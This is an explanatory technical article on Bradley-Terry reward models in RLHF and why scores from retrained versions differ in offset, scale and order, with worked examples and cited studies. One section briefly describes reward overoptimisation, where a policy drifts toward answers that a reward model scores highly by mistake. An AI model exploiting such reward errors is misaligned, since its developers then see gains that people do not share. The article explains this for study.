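# Comparing reward model scores across retrained versions: offset, scale and normalization

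## What does a Bradley-Terry reward model measure, and why is it retrained?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, to write answers that people prefer. Human judges could not read every answer that the policy writes during training, so a second neural network, the reward model, stands in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Developers train the policy to write answers with high scores.

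In many projects, developers repeatedly collect new human choices, train a new version of the reward model, and then train the policy again on the new scores. This makes progress hard to track, because standard training doesn't put the versions on a common scale. If the policy averaged 2 under the last version and averages 9 under the current one, it may have improved a lot, stayed the same, or become worse.

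### From choices to scores

The training data are pairwise preferences, each consisting of a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer a person chose. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn and pick the more helpful one. The workers also indicated how strong their preference was, but the researchers left out the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. The reward model therefore learned only from which reply won, and the data included no rating of how good each reply was on its own.

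Getting from wins and losses to a number takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, builds it up in two steps. Give each item i a hidden strength p(i), a positive number, and suppose that a judge prefers i to j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). An item three times as strong as its rival then wins three times in four. Next, write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, so that scores can take any value, including negative ones. A little algebra gives the form that reward models use:

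P(y1 preferred to y2 given x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt, y1 and y2 are the two answers, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, called the margin. A margin of 0 means people are evenly split, a margin of 1 means 73 percent of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, and a margin of 2 means 88 percent do. The margin is the logarithm of the odds, a unit statisticians call the logit. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula in different units, and Bai and colleagues convert one point of reward model score into about 174 Elo points.

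A Bradley-Terry reward model measures how often people would choose one answer over another, not how good a single answer is. Adding 100 to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. The deep learning textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device" because its zero is arbitrary and can be set separately for each prompt, since training never compares answers to different prompts. Bai and colleagues similarly called their reward model's scores "not directly meaningful" when they checked it for gender bias, and looked instead at the score differences between sentences that varied in one gendered word.

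To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number. For every recorded choice, the model scores both the chosen answer and the rejected one. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. If the two responses score the same, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Minimizing the average loss over all pairs is ordinary logistic regression on score differences.

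Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 2 predicts that people will choose the higher-scored answer 88 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues tested how well margins predict human choices, using comparisons held out from training. The margins of a reward model trained only on helpfulness data matched people's choices very well. A model also trained on data about harmful requests was slightly under-confident, meaning people chose the higher-scored answer somewhat more often than its margins implied.

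### The policy and the KL penalty

In the second half of RLHF, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without some restraint this can take the policy far from the kind of text on which the reward model learned. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting model. The quantity that it maximises is, on average,

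r(x, y) − β log(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)),

where π is the probability that the current policy writes answer y, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model would have written it. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart the two models are. It is zero when they behave identically. The number β sets the price of moving away.

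The KL penalty coefficient can be very small. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001, and their policies typically stayed within a KL divergence of 100, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from the score. They suspected it was unnecessary. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used an even smaller coefficient of 0.0001.

### Why developers train new versions

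As a policy improves, it starts to write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. The reward model still scores these answers, but the scores are extrapolations. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem by pushing the policy toward whatever scores highly, including answers that score highly by mistake.

Bai and colleagues looked for this effect by splitting their comparisons into two halves and training a separate reward model on each. They then trained policies on the first model's scores and used the second model to score the same answers. The two models agreed closely early in policy training, but later the second gave lower scores. The early agreement matters because the gap could otherwise be just a difference in the models' zero points. Some of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to the first model. The problem could be larger than the gap suggests, because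 two models with similar training may share mistakes.

The researchers put the trouble down to a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring answers. Their remedy was to repeat the whole procedure, which is now known as iterated RLHF:

1. The current policy writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts.
2. People choose the answer they prefer in each pair.
3. Developers add these choices to the earlier ones and train a new reward model.
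4. They train the policy on the new model's scores, with the KL penalty.
5. The new policy goes back to the first step.

Anthropic updated its policies in this way roughly once a week for about five weeks. To separate the effect of fresh comparisons from the effect of having more of them, the researchers also trained two policies from datasets of equal size. One dataset came entirely from the earliest model, while the other also included answers from later, better models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed dataset.

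Variants of the loop differ in how much of the old reward model they keep. Wolf and colleagues start every version from the same checkpoint, with a newly randomised output layer. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) do much the same in what they call periodic RLHF. After every 25,600 choices, they return to the initial reward model and fit it again to all the data so far. In both cases the old version influences the new one only through the data it helped to produce. The DeepMind researchers contrast this with online RLHF, in which they adjust a single reward model slightly after each batch of 64 choices.

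A reward model can also be retrained without new human choices. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model that learns only from the starting policy's answers gives a statistically inconsistent estimate once the policy has changed, so collecting more answers from the starting policy would not reliably fix the problem. The proposed correction gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the current policy writes. It retrains the reward model after every few policy updates, so a single training run can produce many versions.

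The cleanest evidence on how much retraining helps comes from simulation, where the judge stays the same throughout. Wolf and colleagues replaced the human judges with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, and trained reward models of 70 million parameters to imitate its choices. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero for policies that moved beyond a divergence of about 200. After four rounds, with the policy restarted each round, scores stayed positive even beyond that divergence. Most of the improvement came by the third round. These are small models, and a gold reward model is more consistent than a crowd of people, so I would not rely on the exact number of rounds.

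Production data show the same pattern. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chat model at Meta and reports tests of four of its reward models on four batches of human choices from September to December 2024. The September reward model predicted 72.5 percent of the choices in the September batch, but only 56 to 58 percent in the three later ones. For choices that annotators made during a live chat, its accuracy on later batches was between 50 and 51 percent, which is about chance. Retraining restored much of the lost accuracy. On the December batch, the November reward model predicted 61.9 percent of the choices and its successor predicted 74.2 percent. Users and prompts also changed over those months, so the policy's drift probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

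### Three versions of one reward model

This example shows how retraining can change scores. Three versions of a reward model score the same four answers (a, b, c and d) to one prompt as follows.

| Answer | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| b | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| c | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| d | 3 | 11 | 11 |

Suppose the old policy averages 2 under version A. Developers then retrain the reward model as version B, and the new policy averages 9 under B, a raw gain of 7 points. A 7-point margin between two answers scored by the same version would mean that people choose the higher-scoring one more than 99.9 percent of the time.

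But every score in the B column is the A score doubled, plus 5. If that rule also holds for the answers the policies write, it holds for their averages too, so an average of 9 under B equals (9 − 5) / 2 = 2 under A, the same as the old policy's average. In that case, the 7-point increase comes entirely from the change of reward model, with 2 points from the doubling and 5 from the added constant. Both policies might even give answer c every time.

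Version C contains the same four numbers as B, but with two of them swapped, so that it places b above c, while A and B place c above b. Suppose the developers had ended up with C instead of B, and the new policy always gave answer b. It would average 9 under C, and the raw gain would again be 7. But version A scores b at 1, so the policy has become worse by A's standard. Someone has to ask people whether they prefer b or c to find out which version is right, because this can't be calculated from the scores.

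Versions can therefore differ in the offset, scale and order of their scores. An offset is a constant added to the scores, such as the 5 in version B, and it may vary from prompt to prompt. It doesn't change the margin between two responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't change the prediction of which one people will choose.

Scale is the factor that stretches or shrinks score differences. B ranks the four answers in the same order as A but predicts stronger preferences. For example, A predicts that 73 percent of people prefer c to b, while B predicts 88 percent. A difference in scale can reflect the labels, the details of the training run, or something about the answers.

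Order is the ranking of the scores. Adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change the order, so no such adjustment can turn A into C.

A normalization is a rule for adjusting scores before comparing them. When Bai and colleagues compared the accuracy of several reward models, they used a simple rule that added an offset to each model's scores so that all the models had the same mean on the test data. This aligns the averages but does not correct differences in scale or order. Other rules are meant to correct more, and each should be judged by which differences in offset, scale and order it can remove and what it must assume about the answers to do so.

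## Which changes to the scores does the training loss ignore?

The constant added to version A's scores to get version B's does not affect the training loss, whatever the data. Doubling the scores normally does, because it changes how strong a preference they predict.

### Offsets cancel

Let C(x) be any function of the prompt alone, and define a second reward model by r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). For two answers to the same prompt, its margin is

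r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = r(x, y1) + C(x) − r(x, y2) − C(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on these margins, so r and r′ have the same loss on every pair. They also have the same pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher score.

A prompt offset is the only change to the scores that preserves every margin. Suppose two reward models, r and r′, agree on all the margins for a prompt x, and let y0 be any answer. Then r′(x, y) − r′(x, y0) = r(x, y) − r(x, y0) for every answer y. Rearranging gives r′(x, y) − r(x, y) = r′(x, y0) − r(x, y0), and the right-hand side does not depend on y. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and shows that they have the same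 optimal policy under the KL penalty.

Offsets do matter when someone compares scores across prompts. Suppose version A scores two answers to another prompt, e and f, at 1 and 4. The two highest-scoring answers of all six are then f at 4 and d at 3. Adding 10 to the scores of both e and f changes no prediction about human choices, but it makes them the top two.

Offsets can also matter within a prompt if several reward models are involved. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studies ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models into one. Suppose one member scores answers b and c at 1 and 2, another scores them at 2 and 1, and the ensemble takes the lower score for each answer, so b and c tie. If the second member's scores all rise by 10, the lower score always comes from the first member and c wins. If the first member's scores rise by 10 instead,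 b wins. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore call the median and the minimum meaningless for such ensembles, and they added a small penalty during training to set the zero point of the scores. An offset in one member doesn't change the ranking under a plain average, because it raises the averages for b and c equally.

Adding a constant to every score leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, but this isn't true for a reward model trained on ratings of single answers. There, the loss grows as the score moves away from the rating, so the ratings determine the zero point of the scores.

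### Each prompt has its own zero

Statisticians use a comparison graph to work out what they can learn from a set of comparisons. Each item is a point, and a line joins two items if someone has compared them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, enough comparisons between two joined items give the difference between their scores, and these differences add up along a path. If b's score is 1 higher than a's, and c's is 1 higher than b's, then c's is 2 higher than a's, even if nobody compared a with c.

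A connected component is a group of items linked by chains of comparisons. Within a component, choosing one score determines all the others. No comparisons link different components, so all the scores in one component can shift by the same amount without changing the loss. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) therefore imposes one condition per component to make the scores unique. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that if nobody compares two groups with each other, no amount of such data can settle how an item in one group ranks against an item in the other.

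*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of Chatbot Arena, which has 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. If the comparisons link all the models, the only change to their scores that the loss ignores is adding the same constant to every score.

In preference data for a reward model, the items are answers to particular prompts. Annotators compare two answers only when both respond to the same prompt, so each prompt's answers form at least one separate component of the comparison graph. A dataset with 50,000 prompts therefore has at least 50,000 free constants, each of which can be added to all the scores in one component without changing the loss.

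The training loss also doesn't compare scores between two versions of a reward model, because each version's loss contains only differences between that version's own scores. Even if both versions learn from the same choices, the offset between them could be 5 for one prompt and −3 for the next. The average score over many prompts then shifts by the average of these offsets, so the apparent gain from one version to the next can depend on which prompts the developers use.

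Comparing answers to different prompts would add some of the missing lines. Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model allows this. They also prove, under assumptions about how quality varies, that such comparisons would give more accurate labels, because the gaps in quality tend to be larger. They assume that answers to different prompts already have true scores on a common scale. Even if such comparisons connected all the prompts, each version would still have one free constant of its own.

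In practice the zeros within a version are not arbitrary, because one network scores every prompt. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features. A feature of the prompt alone, such as its length, has the same value for both answers, so it cancels out of the margin and the comparisons never affect its weight. The comparisons do affect the weight of a feature that differs between answers to the same prompt, such as correctness, and the network then applies that weight to every prompt. If one prompt has only correct answers and another has only wrong ones, the correct answers will therefore tend to score higher, although nobody compared the two sets. This may be sensible, but it depends on how the network generalizes, which may change with retraining.

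In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that these levels are informative. Across the reward models and judges they tested, a prompt's average score correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. However, some of these models were trained on ratings, which do set a level for each prompt.

To isolate the effect of the loss, the researchers trained networks with two different losses on 5,239 prompts with four rated answers each. The first loss penalized errors in an answer's rating relative to the average for its prompt, so prompt offsets didn't change it, just as they don't change the Bradley-Terry loss. The second also penalized errors in the average. The researchers then pooled the answers to 1,123 new prompts and kept the 30 percent that each network scored highest. At 1.7 billion parameters, the network trained with the first loss was slightly better at ordering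 answers to the same prompt, with 76.1 percent of pairs correct against 75.3. But the answers it selected from the pool had an average rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. High pairwise accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable between prompts.

### Constraints that choose a zero

Statisticians remove a free constant by adding a constraint, usually either setting one reference item to zero or making all the scores sum to zero. For version A, setting answer a to zero leaves the scores at 0, 1, 2 and 3, while the sum constraint changes them to −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Both constraints give the same margins.

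What the constraint does change is how uncertain each individual score looks. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, proved that among linear constraints the sum-to-zero constraint gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores. To see why, let b₁, …, bₙ be the estimates that sum to zero. Any other linear constraint subtracts some common shift s from all of them, and s is itself uncertain because it depends on the estimates. The total variance becomes

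Σ Var(bᵢ − s) = Σ Var(bᵢ) − 2 Cov(Σ bᵢ, s) + n Var(s).

The middle term is zero because the bᵢ sum to zero, so the other constraint adds n Var(s) to the total.

The effect can be large. Wu and colleagues analyzed a 2020 survey in which 52 people made 750 comparisons between 21 online activities. A standard software package used "Virtual Meeting" as the reference because it came first in the data. Only 8 of the comparisons involved it, so its position was very uncertain, and setting its score to zero gave all the other activities wide error bars. Under the sum constraint, "Virtual Meeting" had a wide error bar and most of the others had narrow ones.

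A constraint makes the zeros of two reward model versions comparable only if it applies to the same answers in both. If the four scores in the table must sum to zero, version A gives −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and version B gives −3, −1, 1 and 3. This removes the offset, but B's scores are still double A's. If each version's scores must instead sum to zero over its own training answers, and the newer version's training answers are better, zero stands for a different level of quality in each version.

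### Why the scale is different

Multiplying all the scores by a positive number k doesn't change pairwise accuracy, but it multiplies every margin by k, which changes the predicted probabilities. For two neighboring scores in the table, the predicted probability that people choose the higher-scoring answer is σ(1) = 0.731 under version A and σ(2) = 0.881 under version B. A version is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people make each choice, so at most one of these two can be calibrated for the same people and the same answers.

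The two versions have different losses, and which is lower depends on how often people choose the higher-scoring neighbor. If they do so 73.1 percent of the time, the average loss on such pairs is 0.582 for version A and 0.665 for version B. If they do so 88.1 percent of the time, version B has the lower loss, at 0.365 compared with 0.432 for version A.

Choices between answers to the same prompt cannot determine the offset, however many there are. They can determine the scale if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes and there are enough choices to measure the probabilities. When 73.1 percent of people prefer c to b, the log odds are 1, so the margin between c and b must also be 1.

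Older texts describe the strengths of the items as free up to scale. This is equivalent to the scores having a free offset, as Wu and colleagues note, although it can seem to mean that the scores have a free scale. A strength is the exponential of a score, so doubling every strength adds log 2, about 0.69, to every score and leaves every probability unchanged. Multiplying every score by k instead raises every strength to the power k. Answer c is 2.7 times as strong as b in version A and 7.4 times as strong in version B.

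The information about scale comes from people's disagreements. If people always chose the better answer, their choices would reveal which answer is better but not by how much, and doubling all the scores would fit those choices equally well. With logistic noise, a 60–40 split indicates a small gap in scores and a 90–10 split a large one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare noisy and noiseless choices in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and warn that the extra information in noisy choices depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

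The noise distribution also sets the unit of the scores. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that annotators misjudge each answer slightly, and that the difference between an annotator's errors on two answers follows the standard logistic distribution, which has a scale parameter of 1. If the errors were twice as spread out, the gap in quality would have to be twice as large to produce the same split in preferences.

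Annotators may well change between rounds of data collection. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models raters who give limited attention to the answers, with a multiplier β for how much of the true difference in reward affects their choice. If β is the same for every pair, the learned scores are β times the true reward. More careful raters could therefore double all the scores without any change in the quality of the answers. Each version could be calibrated to its own raters, and the choices alone would not show whether quality or attention had changed.

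If attention varies from pair to pair, there may be no scores that reproduce the choices. In Xing's example, answer u is truly better than v, and v is better than w. People choose u over v and u over w 60 percent of the time each, and v over w 88 percent of the time, because the difference between v and w is easy to notice. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but if the data contain each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit puts v above u, since v wins more comparisons overall. If u against v appeared five times as often as either other pair, the fit would put u first.

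*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting reward depends on which policy's answers people compared. Iterated RLHF changes that policy in every round. Two versions of a reward model could therefore differ in scale, and even rank answers differently, despite unlimited data and stable human preferences.

Real datasets are also limited. Sun and colleagues observe that each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so the observed split is always 100 to 0. The loss on that pair keeps falling as its margin grows, however large the margin already is. Bong and Rinaldo describe the same problem for an item that wins all its comparisons, whose best-fitting score is infinite. If a reward model could score every answer independently, each of these margins would grow without limit. They stay finite because one network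 must fit many similar pairs with conflicting choices, and because training stops at some point.

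## Why do two training runs stretch the scores differently, and by how much?

Under ideal conditions, they wouldn't. Suppose that a share q of people prefer answer y1 to answer y2, and that a reward model gives the pair a margin of d. Its average loss on the pair is

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d).

The slope of this loss with respect to d is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = q, which means d equals the log odds, log(q / (1 − q)). With unlimited choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model and a network flexible enough to fit them, every training run would end with the same margins in logits, although each run could still have its own offset for each prompt.

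Real training runs depart from this ideal when q changes in the data or in the loss, when training stops before the margins reach their best values, or when the loss has no single set of best margins.

### Labels that a network can fit perfectly

Most pairs appear only once in the training data, so the observed q is usually 1 and no finite margin minimizes the loss. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.018 at a margin of 4. The scale therefore depends on how long the developers train and at what learning rate.

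In the simplest case, gradient descent directly adjusts the margin of a single pair, starting from zero. Let t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For small steps, the margin d follows the equation d + e^d = t + 1. It reaches 2 when t is 8.4 and 4 when t is 57.6, so going from 2 to 4 takes about six times as long as going from 0 to 2. After that, each doubling of t adds about 0.7 to the margin. In this example, doubling the number of epochs (passes over the data) has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

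Weight decay limits this growth by shrinking the network's weights slightly at every step. In the one-pair example, adding a penalty of (λ/2)d² to the loss has the same effect, and the margin stops growing where 1 − σ(d) = λd. That gives a margin of 1.63 for λ = 0.1, 3.36 for λ = 0.01 and 5.25 for λ = 0.001. All three settings rank the chosen answer first, so you can't tell from pairwise accuracy which one the developers used.

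A stopping rule can also set the scale. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models to measure how much their scores vary, and set the first stage of training to stop once the loss reached 0.3. If every pair had the same margin in the right direction, a loss of 0.3 would correspond to a margin of 1.05, and a loss of 0.1 to a margin of 2.25.

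In a real network, conflicting labels slow the growth of the margins. Training for a single epoch also slows it, because the network trains on each label only once and has little chance to memorize it. The margins should grow most when developers make several passes over a small dataset.

### Smoothed and flipped labels

Label smoothing is a common way to stop margins from growing without limit. With smoothing m, the loss treats each recorded choice as if the chosen answer had won with probability 1 − m and lost with probability m. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* that the best margin for a single pair is then log((1 − m)/m), which is about 2.94 for m = 0.05 and 4.60 for m = 0.01. If two versions are trained on the same choices, the one with smoothing of 0.01 could therefore have margins more than 50% larger on the clearest pairs.

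Labeling mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose annotators accidentally click the answer they don't prefer 10 percent of the time. At a true margin of 2, 88.1 percent of people prefer the better answer, but it wins only 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119 = 80.5 percent of the recorded choices. The reward model therefore learns a margin of 1.42, the log odds of 80.5 percent.

Smoothing by m has the same effect on the best margin as flipping a share m of the labels at random, because both replace q with (1 − m)q + m(1 − q). The table shows the learned margin for several true margins.

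| True margin | Share preferring the better answer | Learned margin, 5% flipped or smoothed | Learned margin, 10% flipped or smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.68 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.28 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.65 | 2.05 |

Flipping 10 percent of the labels removes 22 percent of a margin of 1 but 49 percent of a margin of 4. The learned margin stays below ln 9, or 2.20, however large the true margin is. If one round of annotators is more careful than the next, the two versions will differ most on the pairs with a clear winner, and multiplying all the scores by one number can't correct this.

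Lin and colleagues measured the effect of smoothing on reward models trained for one epoch on 99,926 pairs, starting from DeBERTa-v3-base, a small pretrained language model. They tested the models on 22,561 pairs with new prompts. When they smoothed all the labels from a given data source by the same amount, about 0.04 on average, the margins were 17 percent smaller than with ordinary labels, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. The formula for smoothing predicts a reduction of 11 percent at a margin of 1.5 and 20 percent at a margin of 3, so the measured reduction is about what one would expect.

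The researchers also varied the amount of smoothing from pair to pair while keeping the average the same. When a separate model set the amounts, based on how clear each preference seemed, the margins were 90 percent as large as with ordinary labels. When the researchers shuffled those amounts among the pairs from each source, the margins fell to 82 percent. Accuracy again stayed within a fraction of a percentage point. The scale therefore depends on which pairs are smoothed more, as well as on the overall amount of smoothing.

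### Differences that the reward model cannot see

Economists also face this scale problem with logit models, which have the same mathematical form as the Bradley-Terry model. They use these models to study choices such as whether to commute by car or bus. An option's value is the sum of a part the model can predict from factors such as price and travel time, and a part that depends on factors the researcher did not observe. From the choices, researchers can estimate only the predictable part divided by the spread of the unobserved part. If the estimated effect of price is twice as large in one city as in another, commuters there may care twice as much about price, or the spread of the unobserved part may be half as large.

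The same ambiguity applies to reward models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model assumes a fixed shape for the random variation in each answer's quality. If the true spread changes between two rounds of data collection, the scores must stretch or shrink to fit the new choices.

Differences between annotators are one source of unobserved variation. Suppose that half of them prefer y1 to y2 with a margin of 4 and the other half are indifferent. The average margin is 2, but y1 wins (98.2 + 50) / 2 = 74.1 percent of the choices, which corresponds to a margin of only 1.05. If the developers recruit only annotators with a margin of 2 for the next round, the new version will learn that margin. The scale for this pair nearly doubles, although the average strength of preference is the same.

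The reward model's own limitations also act like noise. If a network can't detect a factual error in an answer, people's reactions to that error affect its training like random choices. A well-calibrated but less accurate reward model therefore has smaller margins. For their experiments on policy training, Banerjee and colleagues trained a second group of 20 reward models on about 9,200 comparisons, and these correctly predicted an average of 58.6 percent of the choices in a held-out set. If a calibrated model had that accuracy and the same margin on every pair, the margin would be 0.35. The reward models that Lin and colleagues trained with ordinary labels had an accuracy of about 74.6 percent, which corresponds to a margin of 1.08.

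These two groups learned from different data, so the comparison only illustrates the size of the effect. But it suggests that scores will tend to spread out as developers add data or use larger networks, even if people's preferences and the quality of the labels stay the same. A policy whose answers are all better than the reference answers would then seem to improve with each new version of the reward model, even though its answers hadn't changed.

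### Attention and habits

Besides the attention multiplier β, which can stretch or shrink all the margins, Xing's model includes defaults, such as a preference for a familiar format or a concise answer, which might affect choices even when annotators ignore the substance of the answers. If each answer has its own default b and attention is the same for every pair, the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, with a score of βR + b, where R is the answer's true reward.

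Attention can then change the order of the answers as well as the scale of their scores. Suppose a thorough answer has a true reward of 2 and no default advantage, while a concise one has a true reward of 1 and a default advantage of 0.8. At β = 1, their scores are 2 and 1.8, and the thorough answer comes first. If the annotators are tired and β falls to 0.5, the scores become 1 and 1.3, and the concise answer comes first, even though the true rewards and default advantages are the same.

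### Preferences that no set of scores can reproduce

In the cases so far, more data from the same people would usually bring two versions closer together. It may not when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, because the best fit then depends on which policy wrote the answers.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* explains why. When both answers in every comparison come from the same policy, minimizing the loss makes each answer's predicted win rate equal its actual win rate, on average over the policy's answers. The predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong. If the policy starts to write some answers more often, these averages change, and the scores must change to match them.

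For example, suppose that 73.1 percent of people prefer u to v, v to w, and u to w. Fitted alone, each pair would get a margin of 1. But if u is 1 above v and v is 1 above w, then u is 2 above w, so no scores fit all three pairs. When the policy writes the three answers equally often, the best fit puts u 0.68 above v and 1.37 above w. If the policy changes to writing v 80 percent of the time and u and w 10 percent each, the u-v and v-w comparisons carry more weight, and the best fit puts u 0.92 above v and 1.84 above w. The scale grows by about a third, even with unlimited data and no change in people's preferences.

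Randomly flipped labels can produce preferences like these even when the true preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier table, flipping 10 percent of the labels turns a true margin of 1 into 0.78 and a true margin of 2 into 1.42. Two steps with a true margin of 1 therefore add up to about 1.55 instead of 1.42, so datasets of close pairs and distant pairs imply slightly different scales.

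A small change in the mix of labelers can even change which answer scores highest. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with three groups of people and three answers. The first group always prefers y2 to y1, the second always prefers y1 to y3, and the third always prefers y3 to y2. Each group is evenly split on the other two pairs. The second and third groups are the same size. If the first is slightly smaller than the others, y1 gets the highest score, and if it is slightly larger, y2 does.

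The researchers therefore expect iterated RLHF to need a completely relearned reward model in each round. They propose a network that reads both answers and directly predicts which one will be chosen. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, its predictions don't depend on the policy that wrote the answers.

Xing used votes from Chatbot Arena to measure how badly real preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model. The test uses the fact that when scores fit every pair exactly, the log odds around any loop of comparisons add up to zero. In the example above, the log odds of u over v, v over w, and w over u are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. After removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 language models. The best-fitting scores left 4.2 percent of the variation in the log odds unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5 percent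 in simulations where the Bradley-Terry model was true. The excess is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008).

This test may understate the problem for reward models because Chatbot Arena compares whole language models, and averaging over thousands of prompts and voters can hide disagreements about particular answers. Averaging can also create loops of its own, as Xing notes, so the result doesn't show that limited attention is the cause.

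### The distance between two answers' representations

The last cause is the size of the numbers inside the network. Before its final layer, a reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The final layer multiplies each number by its own weight, from a list w, and adds up the results. If the representations of two answers are h1 and h2, the margin between them is w · (h1 − h2). Doubling all the representations while keeping w the same would double every margin.

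The distance between h1 and h2 also affects how quickly the margin grows. When people choose the first answer, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds η(1 − σ(d))(h1 − h2) to the weights of the final layer. This raises the margin by

η (1 − σ(d)) ‖h1 − h2‖²,

where ‖h1 − h2‖ is the distance between the two representations. If one pair is three times as far apart as another and has the same prediction error, its margin grows nine times as much in the same step.

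In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to the rest of the network. They show that if the representations change smoothly with the network's weights, the size of an update is at most a constant times the prediction error, 1 − σ(d), times the distance. They also grouped real pairs by prediction error and found that, within each group, pairs that were farther apart produced larger updates.

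The effect differs by subject. RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, has categories for chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Xie and colleagues found that the two answers in a reasoning pair, such as a working program and a copy with one bug, had the most similar representations and produced the smallest updates. Representations were much farther apart in safety pairs, where one answer might refuse a harmful request while the other complies.

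The size of the updates doesn't change where the loss reaches its minimum, so it wouldn't matter if training continued to that point. Developers usually stop earlier, when the margins for distant pairs have grown closer to their best values than the margins for similar pairs have. A new version with a different base model or mix of data could therefore stretch the scores for chat more than the scores for code, in which case a single scale factor for the whole version would be wrong for both.

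Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, a modified loss. It multiplies the loss on each pair by the recent average distance divided by that pair's distance, so that pairs of similar responses count for more. They use a running average because the overall size of the representations can drift during training. NormBT improved performance on the reasoning category by more than 5 percent in some of their tests. It removes much of one source of uneven learning, but it doesn't align one version's scores with another's.

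### How much do the scores of retrained models differ?

Changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the new output layer, has a modest effect on the scale. Lin and colleagues trained reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss using three different seeds. The average size of the margins on the test pairs was 1.45, 1.57 and 1.46, so the largest was 8 percent above the smallest. Accuracy ranged from 74.3 to 74.9 percent. When they repeated the runs with the same seeds and training schedule, they got average margins of 1.42, 1.54 and 1.47.

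Changing the loss had a larger effect. The researchers also trained models with four modified losses, using the same data and base model. The average margin across the three seeds was 1.49 with the ordinary loss, 1.45 with NormBT and 1.27 with APLOT, which subtracts a different amount from each pair's margin before calculating the loss. APLOT's average margin was 15 percent smaller than the ordinary loss's, while its accuracy was less than one percentage point lower.

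These differences are all much smaller than the doubling between versions A and B in the table of three versions. But Lin and colleagues trained on the same pairs every time, whereas iterated RLHF also changes the policy, the prompts and often the annotators. The 8 percent is better read as the difference that remains when developers hold everything else constant.

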